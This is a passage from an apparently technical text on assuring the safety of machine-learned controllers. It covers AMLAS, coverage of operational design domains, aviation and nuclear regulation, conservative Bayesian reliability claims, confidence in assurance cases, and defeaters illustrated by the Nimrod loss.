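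**Requirements assurance** translates those needs into quantities that suit machine learning. In the example, the detector must reach a mean average precision of 0.90, a score that combines missed, false and misplaced detections. It must maintain that score under specified levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign. The argument is that a model meeting these targets also meets the vehicle's requirements, and the evidence comes from expert review or from simulating a car whose detector meets the targets.

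A combined score could stay above 0.90 even if the detector placed signs two metres from their true positions, so the team has to show that the threshold rules out errors of that size. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, makes the general point that approving a formal version of a requirement records a decision but does not prove that it captures what people meant.

**Data management** produces three datasets: one for development, one for the developers' own tests, and one for verification, which someone other than the developers collects and manages. The team argues that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, citing a log of how it obtained them and the results of checks on each property. In the example, the images came from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove signs that British roads do not have. The car's camera also differs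 from the one that took the pictures, so the team argues that the two perform comparably. There were too few images of heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones, and the case now assumes that synthetic rain looks enough like real rain.

Balancing the training data can make them less realistic. The example calls for equal numbers of every road sign, although drivers see some signs far more often than others. Good training data therefore need not match the frequencies on the road, and a log entry that only calls the data "representative" does not specify what they represent.

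**Model learning** produces the results of the developers' own tests and a log of their choices and reasons. The argument is that the type of model, its parameters and the development process suit the safety requirements. The developers in the example start from a network that had worked in a self-driving truck, because they believe the road looks similar enough from a car. Several of the networks they train meet the requirements, so they choose one by weighing missed signs against false detections.

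**Verification** tests the chosen model on data kept from its developers, and sometimes adds a mathematical proof. It supports the claim that the model meets its requirements on inputs that played no part in development. Verification data should be deliberately hard, with extra images of fog, low light and half-hidden signs. This is a good way to find faults, but the team can't estimate the failure rate on the road from the share of failures alone. It also has to know how often these conditions occur there.

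The fog example shows how a proof can depend on an assumed value. In an illustrative plot, the detector meets its target until a mathematical measure of fog reaches 0.5. If fog never exceeds that level in normal operation, the team can argue that the detector is robust enough. But someone has to show what 0.5 looks like on a real road and how often fog in Britain exceeds it.

**Deployment** has its own record, the deployment assumptions log, which lists the hardware, sensors and software libraries the developers expected, the inputs the model should receive, and ways to detect when the car leaves its intended conditions. The evidence consists of tests on the real equipment and a monitoring plan. In the example, the car's small computer stores the weights less precisely than the developers' machines did, so the team repeats the verification on the car's hardware. The argument must also show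 that somebody will deal with any assumption that fails in service.

Monitoring a system in use can reopen the earliest stage of the assurance process. Paterson and colleagues describe a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer that went through AMLAS and is now in clinical use. Its use revealed a hazard the designers had not listed, in which the system correctly found cancer but marked too little of the tissue. This led to a re-evaluation of the original hazard analysis.

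Paterson and colleagues leave open how to set precise safety metrics, how to justify the required properties of the data, and how to ensure the evidence stays valid through the system's life. A weak assumption could most easily go unnoticed in these areas, so a completed set of AMLAS diagrams shows that a team has addressed each subject but not that its answers are good.

AMLAS also mainly addresses supervised learning, in which a model trains before deployment on examples labelled with the right answer. Many learned controllers instead train by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. One team applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. The team found it hard even to define unsafe treatment.

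*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) presents an adapted version called AMLAS-RL, using the example of a delivery vehicle that finds its way to a goal. The stages no longer separate cleanly, because developers write the reward during model learning, but the reward influences which situations the system explores and so what data it learns from. If the reward for a collision-avoidance controller punished alerts heavily, the controller might rarely issue one in training and would learn little about what happens afterwards. A data check made before developers chose the reward could not reveal that gap. The paper leaves the evidence for training in simulation and then deploying on a physical robot to future work, so for now AMLAS-RL offers little help with the simulator row of the log.

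### How much of the domain the tests reach

An operational design domain is the set of stated conditions in which a system is meant to work and for which its safety case holds. The six features in the stop-sign detector's requirements already give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and the example requires data on every viable one.

Regulators rely heavily on this domain because they cannot trace a network's behaviour. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's latest concept paper, reports that the regulator calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who cannot connect an output to a rule can at least show that it occurred within the declared conditions. EASA expects the test data to cover the whole domain, but researchers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, complain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework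 for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) that EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define the domain.

Another DLR paper shows how hard it is to cover even a small domain. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, use VerticalCAS, an experimental collision-avoidance system with five variables: the height between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are closest, and the previous advisory. They divide each variable into steps, such as 30 feet of height or one second of time. The full grid has

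100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells.

They then shrink it. In their scenarios the other aircraft always flies level, so its vertical speed needs only one step. They also merge the nine possible previous advisories into one, which leaves 192,000 cells. Next, they remove encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart in height to come within 100 feet of each other in the time left. At a maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet a minute, or about 53 feet a second, the greatest height difference that matters with *τ* seconds to go is

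*h* = 100 + 53*τ* feet,

up to the domain's limit of 1,500 feet. With ten seconds left, the team can ignore anything beyond about 630 feet. Finally, it removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart. That leaves 76,416 cells, and tests have to reach every one of them.

The team's 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations fell in 2,001 of the domain's 76,416 cells, or 2.6%. Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, so the low figure does not count against VerticalCAS, but it shows that a large dataset can leave most of a domain without data. The method also lists the 74,415 empty cells, which engineers can turn into new test scenarios.

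Stefani and colleagues argue that their constraints discard no combination relevant to safety. This is convincing for aircraft that cannot meet in time, but less so for aircraft that are moving apart, because a pilot can turn a climb into a descent. Most of the reduction comes from the earlier step, which fixed the other aircraft in level flight and merged the previous advisories. At Überlingen, both aircraft were descending and the outcome depended on advisories the software had already issued, so a test set could fill all 76,416 cells without including anything like that accident. Stefani and colleagues present their study as a proof of concept, but a real assurance case would have to log each removal as an assumption with its own evidence.

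Even full coverage would show only that at least one test had reached each cell, as Stefani and colleagues acknowledge. The network could still have given the wrong advice there.

Detecting an exit from the domain has a similar limit. Software can easily detect that the other aircraft is 1,600 feet above when the domain ends at 1,500, but it can't check for a condition that the domain's list leaves out, such as a third aircraft or a transponder that reports the wrong height.

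### What aviation's new documents cover

EUROCAE, a European standards body, and SAE International are jointly writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the committee responsible, lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, had earlier scheduled publication for June. A first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments.

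The draft of the first issue covers only supervised learning, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes functions above level C on aviation's scale of development assurance levels, which runs from A, where an error could be catastrophic, to E, where an error would have no effect on safety. It would therefore probably not cover a network that replaced the logic of a collision-avoidance system. Reinforcement learning has to wait for a second issue, and EUROCAE lists June 2027 as the due date for a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

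The first issue of the standard does not cover human factors either, although a separate report on them is in preparation. A manufacturer could therefore follow the standard in full and still have to look elsewhere for evidence of its pilots' five-second response.

EASA has moved faster on guidance than on binding rules. Its second concept paper, from March 2024, covered systems that assist or cooperate with people. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the paper concentrated on supervised learning, and EASA would at first accept no learned component at levels A or B. EASA (2026) dates its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI to 10 November 2025. It wrote them in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that they cover supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, but leave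 reinforcement learning for a later extension. A second proposal, planned for 2026, was to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

On 3 June 2026, EASA released a draft of its third concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning to its guidance, and it took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft also covers symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge, and operations with no person present. Concept papers are not binding, so the draft indicates EASA's thinking but gives a company with a controller trained by trial and error no settled European rule to meet.

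The draft also proposes a rule that would create a new kind of assumed value. As *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes it, a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where a failure would be catastrophic. The proposal has some merit, since a strict standard can keep a useful safety device out of the cockpit. But how much evidence is required would then depend on an estimate of the benefit, and for collision avoidance that estimate depends on how pilots respond.

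The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the FAA's approach as starting from applications, whereas EASA's starts from standards. The FAA uses existing rules where it can, begins with functions of low criticality, and settles new questions with each applicant in a document called an issue paper. Its first approvals will concentrate on "learned" systems, which no longer change, rather than "learning" systems, which adapt in service. A controller trained by trial and error and then frozen seems to count as learned, but the roadmap does not give detailed rules for certifying one.

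The FAA has also objected that the joint standard concentrates on how developers produce a model and covers the finished model too little. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties of the finished model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and how fully the data cover the valid inputs, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. The objection is fair, because a careful process can still produce a bad network. But measuring expected error requires test data that resemble operation, so the log still needs its first row under the FAA's approach.

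One neural network has already been through the American process. Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft electronics, trained a small network to recommend cruising altitudes in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the function has level D, the second lowest. Collins described the network's operational design domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance. The project was easier than most in one respect, because engineers could compare the network's answers with those of the algorithm it replaced. They can make the same comparison for networks that imitate the ACAS X tables, but not for a controller that learned its own strategy. The project is also a limited precedent for networks that control an aircraft, because this one only gives advice.

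### Reactor control is still in the simulator

Nuclear regulators have so far published mostly principles for AI rather than detailed requirements. In 2024 the Canadian, British and American regulators issued a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It advises developers to build on existing nuclear safety practice and to base their level of care on the AI's autonomy and the consequences of its failure. It does not set a pass/fail test for learned reactor controllers.

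In the same year, Southwest Research Institute assessed the NRC's regulatory guides to find where they might not fit AI. One kind of gap occurs when a guide assumes that a person will carry out an action. If a company gives that action to a learned controller, the assumption becomes false even though nobody has edited the guide or the safety case that follows it.

Engineers have tried using neural networks to make a reactor's output follow demand since at least the 1990s, and have more recently tried reinforcement learning. But Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, write that the industry has used machine learning for diagnosis and document processing but has kept it out of actuation, the step that moves equipment.

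Lee and colleagues ran their own study, published in December 2025, entirely in simulation. Reactor operators change a reactor's power partly by moving control rods, which absorb neutrons and move in groups called banks. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model, with 360 million parameters, to write rod commands as text. The model first learned what valid commands look like, then which commands go with a desired change in power. A reactor simulator called KOMODO carried out each command, and a run counted as a success if the final power was close enough to the target.

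The team trained versions of the controller on between 1,000 and 100,000 synthetic scenarios and tested each in 2,000 runs. As the number of training scenarios increased, the share of runs that ended within 1% of the target rose from 6% to 92%. The version trained on the most scenarios made no errors of more than 10%. Tan cites the standard rule that if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 2,000 runs that is 0.15%, or one large error in about 670 manoeuvres. This limit applies only to scenarios like the simulated ones.

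The model's choices also did not match the proportions in its training data. Moves of one bank made up about 30% of the training examples but 76% of the model's choices. The model coordinated several banks in fewer than 4% of runs, so these manoeuvres were tested only about 75 times. A safety case that documented a balanced training set would mislead readers about this controller, and would need a separate record of what the controller does when it runs.

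Lee and colleagues also adapted the model to a second, simpler simulator, where it succeeded in more than 94% of runs. This suggests that the method can transfer between reactor models, but it is weaker evidence about a real plant, because the model was adapted to the second simulator before the test. The study covers only single changes of power in normal operation with working sensors, and it does not measure the model's own uncertainty. Lee and colleagues propose using the model alongside verification, monitoring and other layers of protection, and do not present it as safe on its own.

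## How the evidence for an assumed value is checked

Engineers could cite either a colleague's opinion or twenty years of maintenance records to close the log entry for the backup valve's assumed failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. A reviewer has to judge whether the evidence they cited would have been different if the rate were wrong.

### From an expert's opinion to a service record

Expert judgement is usually the weakest evidence for a number, though early in a design it may be the only evidence. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Specialists in safety-critical software see few products and rarely learn a product's true failure rate. A valve specialist probably has the same trouble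 telling two failures per million hours from twenty. Experts are more useful for noticing that a number is absurd or that an analysis has left something out.

A handbook value is based on data from other equipment in other places. It can show how often valves of this type usually fail, but not that this valve, in a hotter or dirtier part of the aircraft, will fail as often.

In an analysis, engineers calculate a number from others they know better. The earlier calculation, for example, derived 461 feet of separation from a delay, an acceleration and a climb rate. An analysis shows what follows from the inputs, but not whether the inputs are right or whether the equation includes everything that matters.

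Engineers can use a simulator to repeat rare and dangerous situations thousands of times, and they may find consequences that nobody had calculated. But they built the simulator, so it probably includes any mistakes in their understanding of the aircraft. If people take part, their reactions are real, although they usually know that something is about to happen.

A test on the real system doesn't need a simulated plant, but the tester still chooses the conditions, and there are seldom many trials. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo work out what engineers can still claim when the mix of situations in the tests differs from the mix in use.

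A service record comes last in this rough order because only it includes conditions that nobody thought to test. It becomes available only after people have been exposed to the risk, and it may lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. In 50,000 decisions, it intervenes twice unnecessarily and misses two real dangers. A coarse log would show four failures without distinguishing the two kinds, which have very different consequences. Salako and Muhammad find that an assessor who reads such a log cautiously to allow for the missing detail can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

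Even a detailed log cannot show what would have happened if the monitor had not acted. If the car brakes and no collision follows, analysts have to reconstruct the alternative using a model with its own assumptions. The Boston radar recordings had a similar limitation, since they showed how crews maneuvered but not whether they saw the other aircraft.

To weigh any of this evidence, Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, recommends measures that compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. One such measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

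log [P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)].

By this measure, simulated encounters in which every pilot responds after five seconds have a ratio of 1, so they have zero weight as evidence about real pilots, no matter how many encounters are run.

The valve example shows how the weight of the evidence grows with data. Mechanics would find a dead backup valve in about one check in a thousand if the assumed rate were right, and in one in a hundred if the true rate were ten times higher. Fifty checks without a dead valve are only 1.6 times as likely under the assumed rate as under the higher one, so they hardly distinguish the two. Three hundred checks without a dead valve are 15 times as likely under the assumed rate. That many checks take 150,000 flight hours, which a fleet could accumulate in a few years but a test bench probably could not.

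### Which numbers could change the verdict

Nobody can collect a service record for every assumption in a safety case. Sensitivity analysis helps engineers decide where they need one. They change an assumed value, repeat the calculation and see whether the claim still holds. For the collision-avoidance example, changing one value at a time gives these limits:

| Assumption | Assumed value | Separation falls below 400 feet at | Change |
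|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's delay | 5 seconds | 7.4 seconds | +49% |
| Warning time | 25 seconds | 22.6 seconds | −10% |
| Steady climb rate | 1,500 feet a minute | 1,286 feet a minute | −14% |
| Vertical acceleration | 0.25 g | about 0.1 g | −61% |

The delay probably needs more attention than the warning time, although its percentage margin is wider. Engineers can measure the warning time in flight trials, and a well-built device will not stray far from the measured value. The delay is much less certain, because many crews near Boston responded more slowly or gently than the software assumed. The acceleration hardly matters, so an expert's estimate may be good enough for it.

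Changing one value at a time can also miss a problem. A delay of 6.5 seconds and a climb rate of 1,400 feet a minute are each within their limits, but together they give 398 feet, and the claim fails. This combination is plausible because a crew that starts late may well climb gently too. Nuclear analysts often vary all the uncertain inputs together at random instead, and 59 runs are enough for one standard statistical bound.

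Engineers can run a learned controller's finished network against slower simulated pilots, without retraining it, to check whether the verdict still holds when the assumed delay is wrong. If it doesn't and they retrain the network, they must repeat the analysis because the network has changed. Varying these four numbers would not reveal that the other aircraft might also descend, as it did at Überlingen, because the equation assumes that aircraft flies level.

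Some doubt therefore concerns the whole calculation. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, propose a simple way to include it. Suppose a safety case claims a failure probability of at most *q*, its assessors are confident with probability *p* that the claim is right, and the failure probability is at most *Q* if it is wrong. The risk on the next flight is then at most

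*pq* + (1 − *p*)*Q*.

With a claimed rate of 10⁻⁹, 99% confidence and a *Q* of 10⁻³, the total is about 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times the claimed figure. Almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong, for instance because of a bad assumption. Halving that chance would halve the total, while proving a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ instead would barely change it.

Safe operation reduces this risk slowly. An assessor who starts with 80% confidence that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵ would need 1,000 accident-free missions to justify even a bound of 10⁻⁴.

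A backup argument can help from the first day. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, notes that regulators like to see material that would be superfluous if the main claim were certain. If there is 90% confidence that the failure probability is 10⁻⁷ per flight, and the probability is 10⁻² if that claim is wrong, the overall risk is about 10⁻³ per flight. If a separate argument showed that the probability could not exceed 10⁻⁴ even if the main claim were wrong, the risk would fall to about 10⁻⁵. In the collision-avoidance case, a backup claim might be that the aircraft still pass about 310 feet apart if the crew take eleven seconds.

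### Why nobody can test for a billion hours

American and European rules require that no catastrophic failure be expected during the operational life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, which gives roughly the same target as the Concorde calculation of one failure in a billion flight hours.

Suppose a system has run for *n* hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it. The chance that it will run for another *n* hours is then about 50–50. More generally, if every constant failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of surviving *m* more hours is

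*n* / (*n* + *m*).

Showing that a controller has even odds of running for a billion hours without failure would take a billion hours of testing, or about 115,000 years. With a thousand copies running continuously, the test would still last more than a century. By the 3/*n* rule, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion hours would take three times as much testing.

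American drivers cause about one death per hundred million miles. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, cite a calculation that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as the average driver. Any significant change to the software during the test could invalidate the miles already driven.

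Nuclear engineers can make more use of testing because a single protection system has a more modest target and is backed by other layers of defence. Rushby says that early nuclear engineers presumed the system had a fault and tested it until a failure probability below one in a thousand demands was credible. By the 3/*n* rule, that takes about 3,000 demands. If they had also been able to claim a 90% chance that the system had no fault, testing to one in a hundred, which takes about 300 demands, would have been enough, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

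Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both evidence of excellent production and independent checks that include statistical testing. Western aviation regulators do not require statistical evidence about design faults, so most of the confidence in an airliner's software must come from the development process.

### Adding what engineers already know

Conservative Bayesian inference combines confidence from the development process with confidence from failure-free operation. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate before testing starts, and hardly anyone could justify one. In the conservative version, engineers specify only the part of the prior they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable distribution consistent with that part.

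In its simplest form, the only input is *θ*, the prior probability that the system is fault-free and will never fail dangerously in its intended use. The system then runs for *n* hours without failure. If it does have a fault, let *x* be the chance that it would have survived those *n* hours by luck. At a constant failure rate, its chance of surviving *n* hours and then *kn* more is *x*^(1+*k*). By Bayes' rule, the probability of surviving the further *kn* hours is at least

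min over *x* in [0, 1] of (*θ* + (1 − *θ*)*x*^(1+*k*)) / (*θ* + (1 − *θ*)*x*).

Nobody knows *x*, so the method uses whichever value gives the lowest answer. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that no more complicated spread of failure rates could give a lower one. The formula gives these minimum chances of survival:

| Prior probability *θ* | Same time again (*k* = 1) | Ten times as long (*k* = 10) | A hundred times as long (*k* = 100) |
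|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

For *θ* = 0.9 and *k* = 10, the worst case is an *x* of about 0.78, which is a faulty system with a 22% chance of failing during the test. This is the worst case because a much less reliable system would probably have failed already, and a much more reliable one would probably survive the next period too.

The earlier formula gives only a 9% chance of surviving ten times as long without the prior. Adding the prior raises the chance to at least 93%, but most of that comes from the 90% the engineers assumed at the start. The result falls back towards *θ* as the forecast extends further, and the formula gives no guarantee if *θ* is zero.

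Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior can be conservative for one claim and not for another. An assessor who wanted to bound the failure rate instead of the chance of survival would therefore have to find the worst case again.

### Extending permission in stages

The method suits staged deployment, in which a company starts with a few vehicles or aircraft and adds more as they operate safely. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a new aircraft system that will run for only about 100,000 hours in its first year. With strong prior assurance, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing could support that year of operation. If the system runs that year without failure, those hours support operation in the next year, when more aircraft will be flying.

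Bishop and colleagues calculated how quickly a fleet can grow this way. With *θ* = 0.92, past operation gives 95% confidence in about five times as much future operation. For a fleet of constant size, one safe year supports the next five. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, the future hours accumulate faster, and the same confidence lasts only

√(5 + 1) − 1 ≈ 1.45 years.

If the company doubled production after five years, the period of confidence would drop from 7.2 years to 5.8. A regulator could use such figures to slow a rollout before that period ends. A single failure would prove that the system is not fault-free, and this version of the method would then no longer support operating it.

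All this assumes that the system and its conditions of use stay the same. When conditions change, some of the old evidence may still count. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has operated through the winter and now faces summer. In their example, an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, partly because difficult scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter driving eventually stops helping. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the car's software fixed and leave changes to the system, which would include retraining, for later work.

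The simple formula also assumes that demands are independent. If successes tend to follow successes, a long safe run is weaker evidence of reliability, because a mediocre system could produce one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that, once an assessor allows for this possibility, further failure-free runs can eventually reduce the confidence a cautious assessor may claim.

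### Whether a learned controller can earn the prior

Engineers might defend a high *θ* by pointing to similar products from the same process that proved fault-free, or to verification methods that have caught nearly every fault in the past. This is difficult even for conventional software, because expensive, careful programmes can still produce serious faults. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

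The argument is even weaker for a learned controller, because engineers can't inspect its weights for faults and training the same design again can produce a network that behaves differently. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that systems with learned components may be ineligible for conservative Bayesian inference, because they have not had the kind of assurance that would justify the prior. The reactor-control model in the earlier example made no large error in 2,000 simulated manoeuvres. Without a defensible *θ*, that record gives roughly even odds that another 2,000 would also be free of large errors, even in the same simulator.

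Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, reserve such priors for systems simple enough to be "possibly perfect". A very small network might qualify if engineers could check its output for every possible input. A simple safety monitor is a better candidate. Bishop and colleagues suggest that, in a mine or factory, a device that brakes a vehicle when it approaches a fixed obstacle too quickly could plausibly have a high chance of being fault-free. They do not expect this for cars on public roads, where dangerous situations are harder to recognise and the right response is less obvious.

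A company could make the more modest claim that a learned controller's failure rate is probably below some small bound. Bishop and colleagues imagine 80% confidence that a car causes at most one accident in 10⁸ kilometres. For the first million kilometres or so, that bound adds only about 1% to the risk, and the simple method works almost as well as it would with *θ* = 0.8. Later the bound becomes a handicap, because the least favourable assumption is that the true rate equals the bound, however long the cars drive safely. The company would need other evidence, such as more extensive simulation, to lower the bound, and would then have to show that the simulation was realistic.

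Doubt about assumed values also limits *θ*, in conventional systems as well as learned ones. Under Rushby's definition, a system has a fault if its assumptions about the world are wrong, even if its software meets its specification. A collision-avoidance system designed for pilots who respond within five seconds is therefore faulty if real pilots routinely take eight. Suppose the case depends on ten assumed values and engineers are 99% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. The assumptions alone then account for nearly all the doubt that a *θ* of 0.9 allows, before any doubt about the network is counted.

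Airliner failures come from faulty requirements rather than faulty software, which suggests that much of the doubt about an assurance case should concern its assumed values. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of the 737 MAX, whose developers had not properly addressed the likelihood and danger of a single faulty sensor.

### The dispute over confidence numbers

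Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in a whole assurance case. An assessor typically assigns a number to each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the numbers step by step up to the top claim. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such techniques for NASA. Most proposals relied on a worked example with a plausible answer, and only two came with any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway then looked for cases in which each technique gave an implausible answer, where possible by slightly changing its inventors' own examples, and found such cases for nine of the twelve.

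Some of the techniques use weighted averages, which can mislead. In the miniature collision-avoidance case, suppose an assessor has 99% confidence in each of the claims about tracking, timing and software, but only 10% in the claim about the crew. A plain average is 77%, but the top claim needs all four to be true, so the case can't justify more than 10% confidence in it.

Graydon and Holloway concluded that these techniques need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. They also worried that the techniques' apparent rigour could lead decision-makers to trust a number that meant very little.

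Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, reply that assessors should put numbers only on arguments they have already judged sound. Assessors first check the logic and the evidence, then search for reasons to doubt them, and only then estimate how much uncertainty remains.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) also change how they calculate confidence. Their earlier methods either multiplied the confidence in each supporting claim or added up the doubts. Both gave very low figures for large cases and took almost no account of the argument's structure, and Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either for general use. In the new method, the formula depends on why a claim has several supports. For example, two different checks for the same fault can raise confidence, but two claims that must both be true cannot.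 They argue that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect the new method.

This answers the objection about implausible results better than the one about validation. A well-chosen formula can avoid absurd answers and still be badly calibrated, and reviewers who judge an argument sound can be wrong. For an assumption, the input is still an expert's estimate of the probability that it is true, which is the kind of estimate Strigini and Povyakalo distrust. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports that Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute values and use them for comparison. This is sensible, because comparing even rough values can show that the case depends more on the pilots' delay than on the software, and that the next month's work should go into observing pilots.

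Conservative Bayesian inference needs more than a comparison, because someone has to justify the value of *θ* itself. Raising *θ* from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the chance of surviving the next period from 60% to 93%. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims turned out to be wrong, and how badly. Aviation has decades of such history in its mandatory repair orders, which Strigini's group is preparing to analyze. Learned controllers in critical roles have almost no comparable history, so for now their developers would have to take a figure from conventional systems and argue that it still applies.

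## How defeated arguments are handled

Suppose a team finishes its collision-avoidance case, and an engineer then finds the Boston radar recordings. The recordings give the engineer a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the step from the evidence to the claim. They do not prove that the aircraft is unsafe, but somebody has to decide whether the case still supports permission to fly. The right response depends on which part of the argument is in doubt.

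### Three doubts about one battery

The idea of a defeated argument comes from philosophy. John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes reasoning that gives good grounds for a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Someone who has seen only white swans has reason to believe that all swans are white, but must drop that belief on seeing a black one, even though every earlier observation was correct. The black swan is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the conclusion false.

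An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence does not support the conclusion, which may still be true. Pollock's example is an ornithologist, Herbert, who reports that not all swans are white. If a reliable friend warns that Herbert is incompetent, Herbert's report is no longer much reason to believe the claim, but he could be right by accident.

Suppose a small drone is about to make an inspection flight. The claim is that its battery holds enough charge for the mission. The evidence is that the battery monitor reads 80% and the mission normally uses 50%.

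- **Rebutting:** the headwind is so strong that the flight will use 90%. The claim is false.
- **Undercutting:** the battery is very cold, and a cold battery may deliver much less energy than its charge suggests. The reading is correct but no longer shows that there is enough.
- **Undermining:** nobody has calibrated the monitor, so the 80% may itself be wrong.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, use all three categories. Pollock has only two, and would probably count the faulty monitor as undercutting.

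The distinction matters in practice because each problem calls for a different remedy. The operator can respond to the wind by postponing the flight, to the cold by warming the battery, and to the doubtful reading by calibrating the monitor.

In the collision-avoidance case, the Boston recordings rebut the assumption that crews respond as the software expects, at least around Boston. Discovering that every simulated pilot took exactly five seconds to respond would only undercut the simulation as evidence about real crews, who might still be quick enough.

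Defeaters can also be defeated. If the forecast of a headwind turns out to be for the next day, the original argument about the battery stands again.

### The Nimrod was "safe anyway"

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that engineers often question their own arguments implicitly. A later reviewer can't check a doubt that nobody wrote down. The Nimrod safety case was worse, because its writers recorded many doubts and still treated the aircraft as safe.

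BAE Systems wrote the safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave's review found that many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. Writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. When BAE Systems presented the work as complete, about 40% of the hazards in its log were still open and another 30% or so were unclassified. The customer accepted the case without realising this.

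Thirty years of flying is evidence about an aircraft, but in this case an undercutting defeater weakened it. Engineers had added air-to-air refuelling in the 1980s, so the earlier flights provided little evidence about its hazards. The fatal fire started just after the aircraft had refuelled in the air.

*CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) cites the Nimrod aircraft to show how people who set out only to prove a claim can fall into confirmation bias, noticing support and overlooking problems. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would start by looking for what could go wrong.

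### Gaining confidence by removing doubts

Eliminative argumentation makes the search for doubts part of the method. It goes back to Francis Bacon, who argued in 1620 that people should establish a theory by ruling out the reasons it might be false. Goodenough and colleagues apply this idea to assurance cases, and they consider evidence valuable only once somebody can say which doubt it removes.

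Their example is the keypad of a medical device, with the claim that its markings are unambiguous. The claim would be false if an expert review found ambiguous markings, or if users made mistakes because of them. The team has a review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors. It then considers how each of these could mislead:

- The experts may have reviewed an old design, or reviewed it badly.
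- The logs may be inaccurate.
- The trials may have been too few to expose every ambiguity.
- The users in the trials, or the conditions, may have been untypical.

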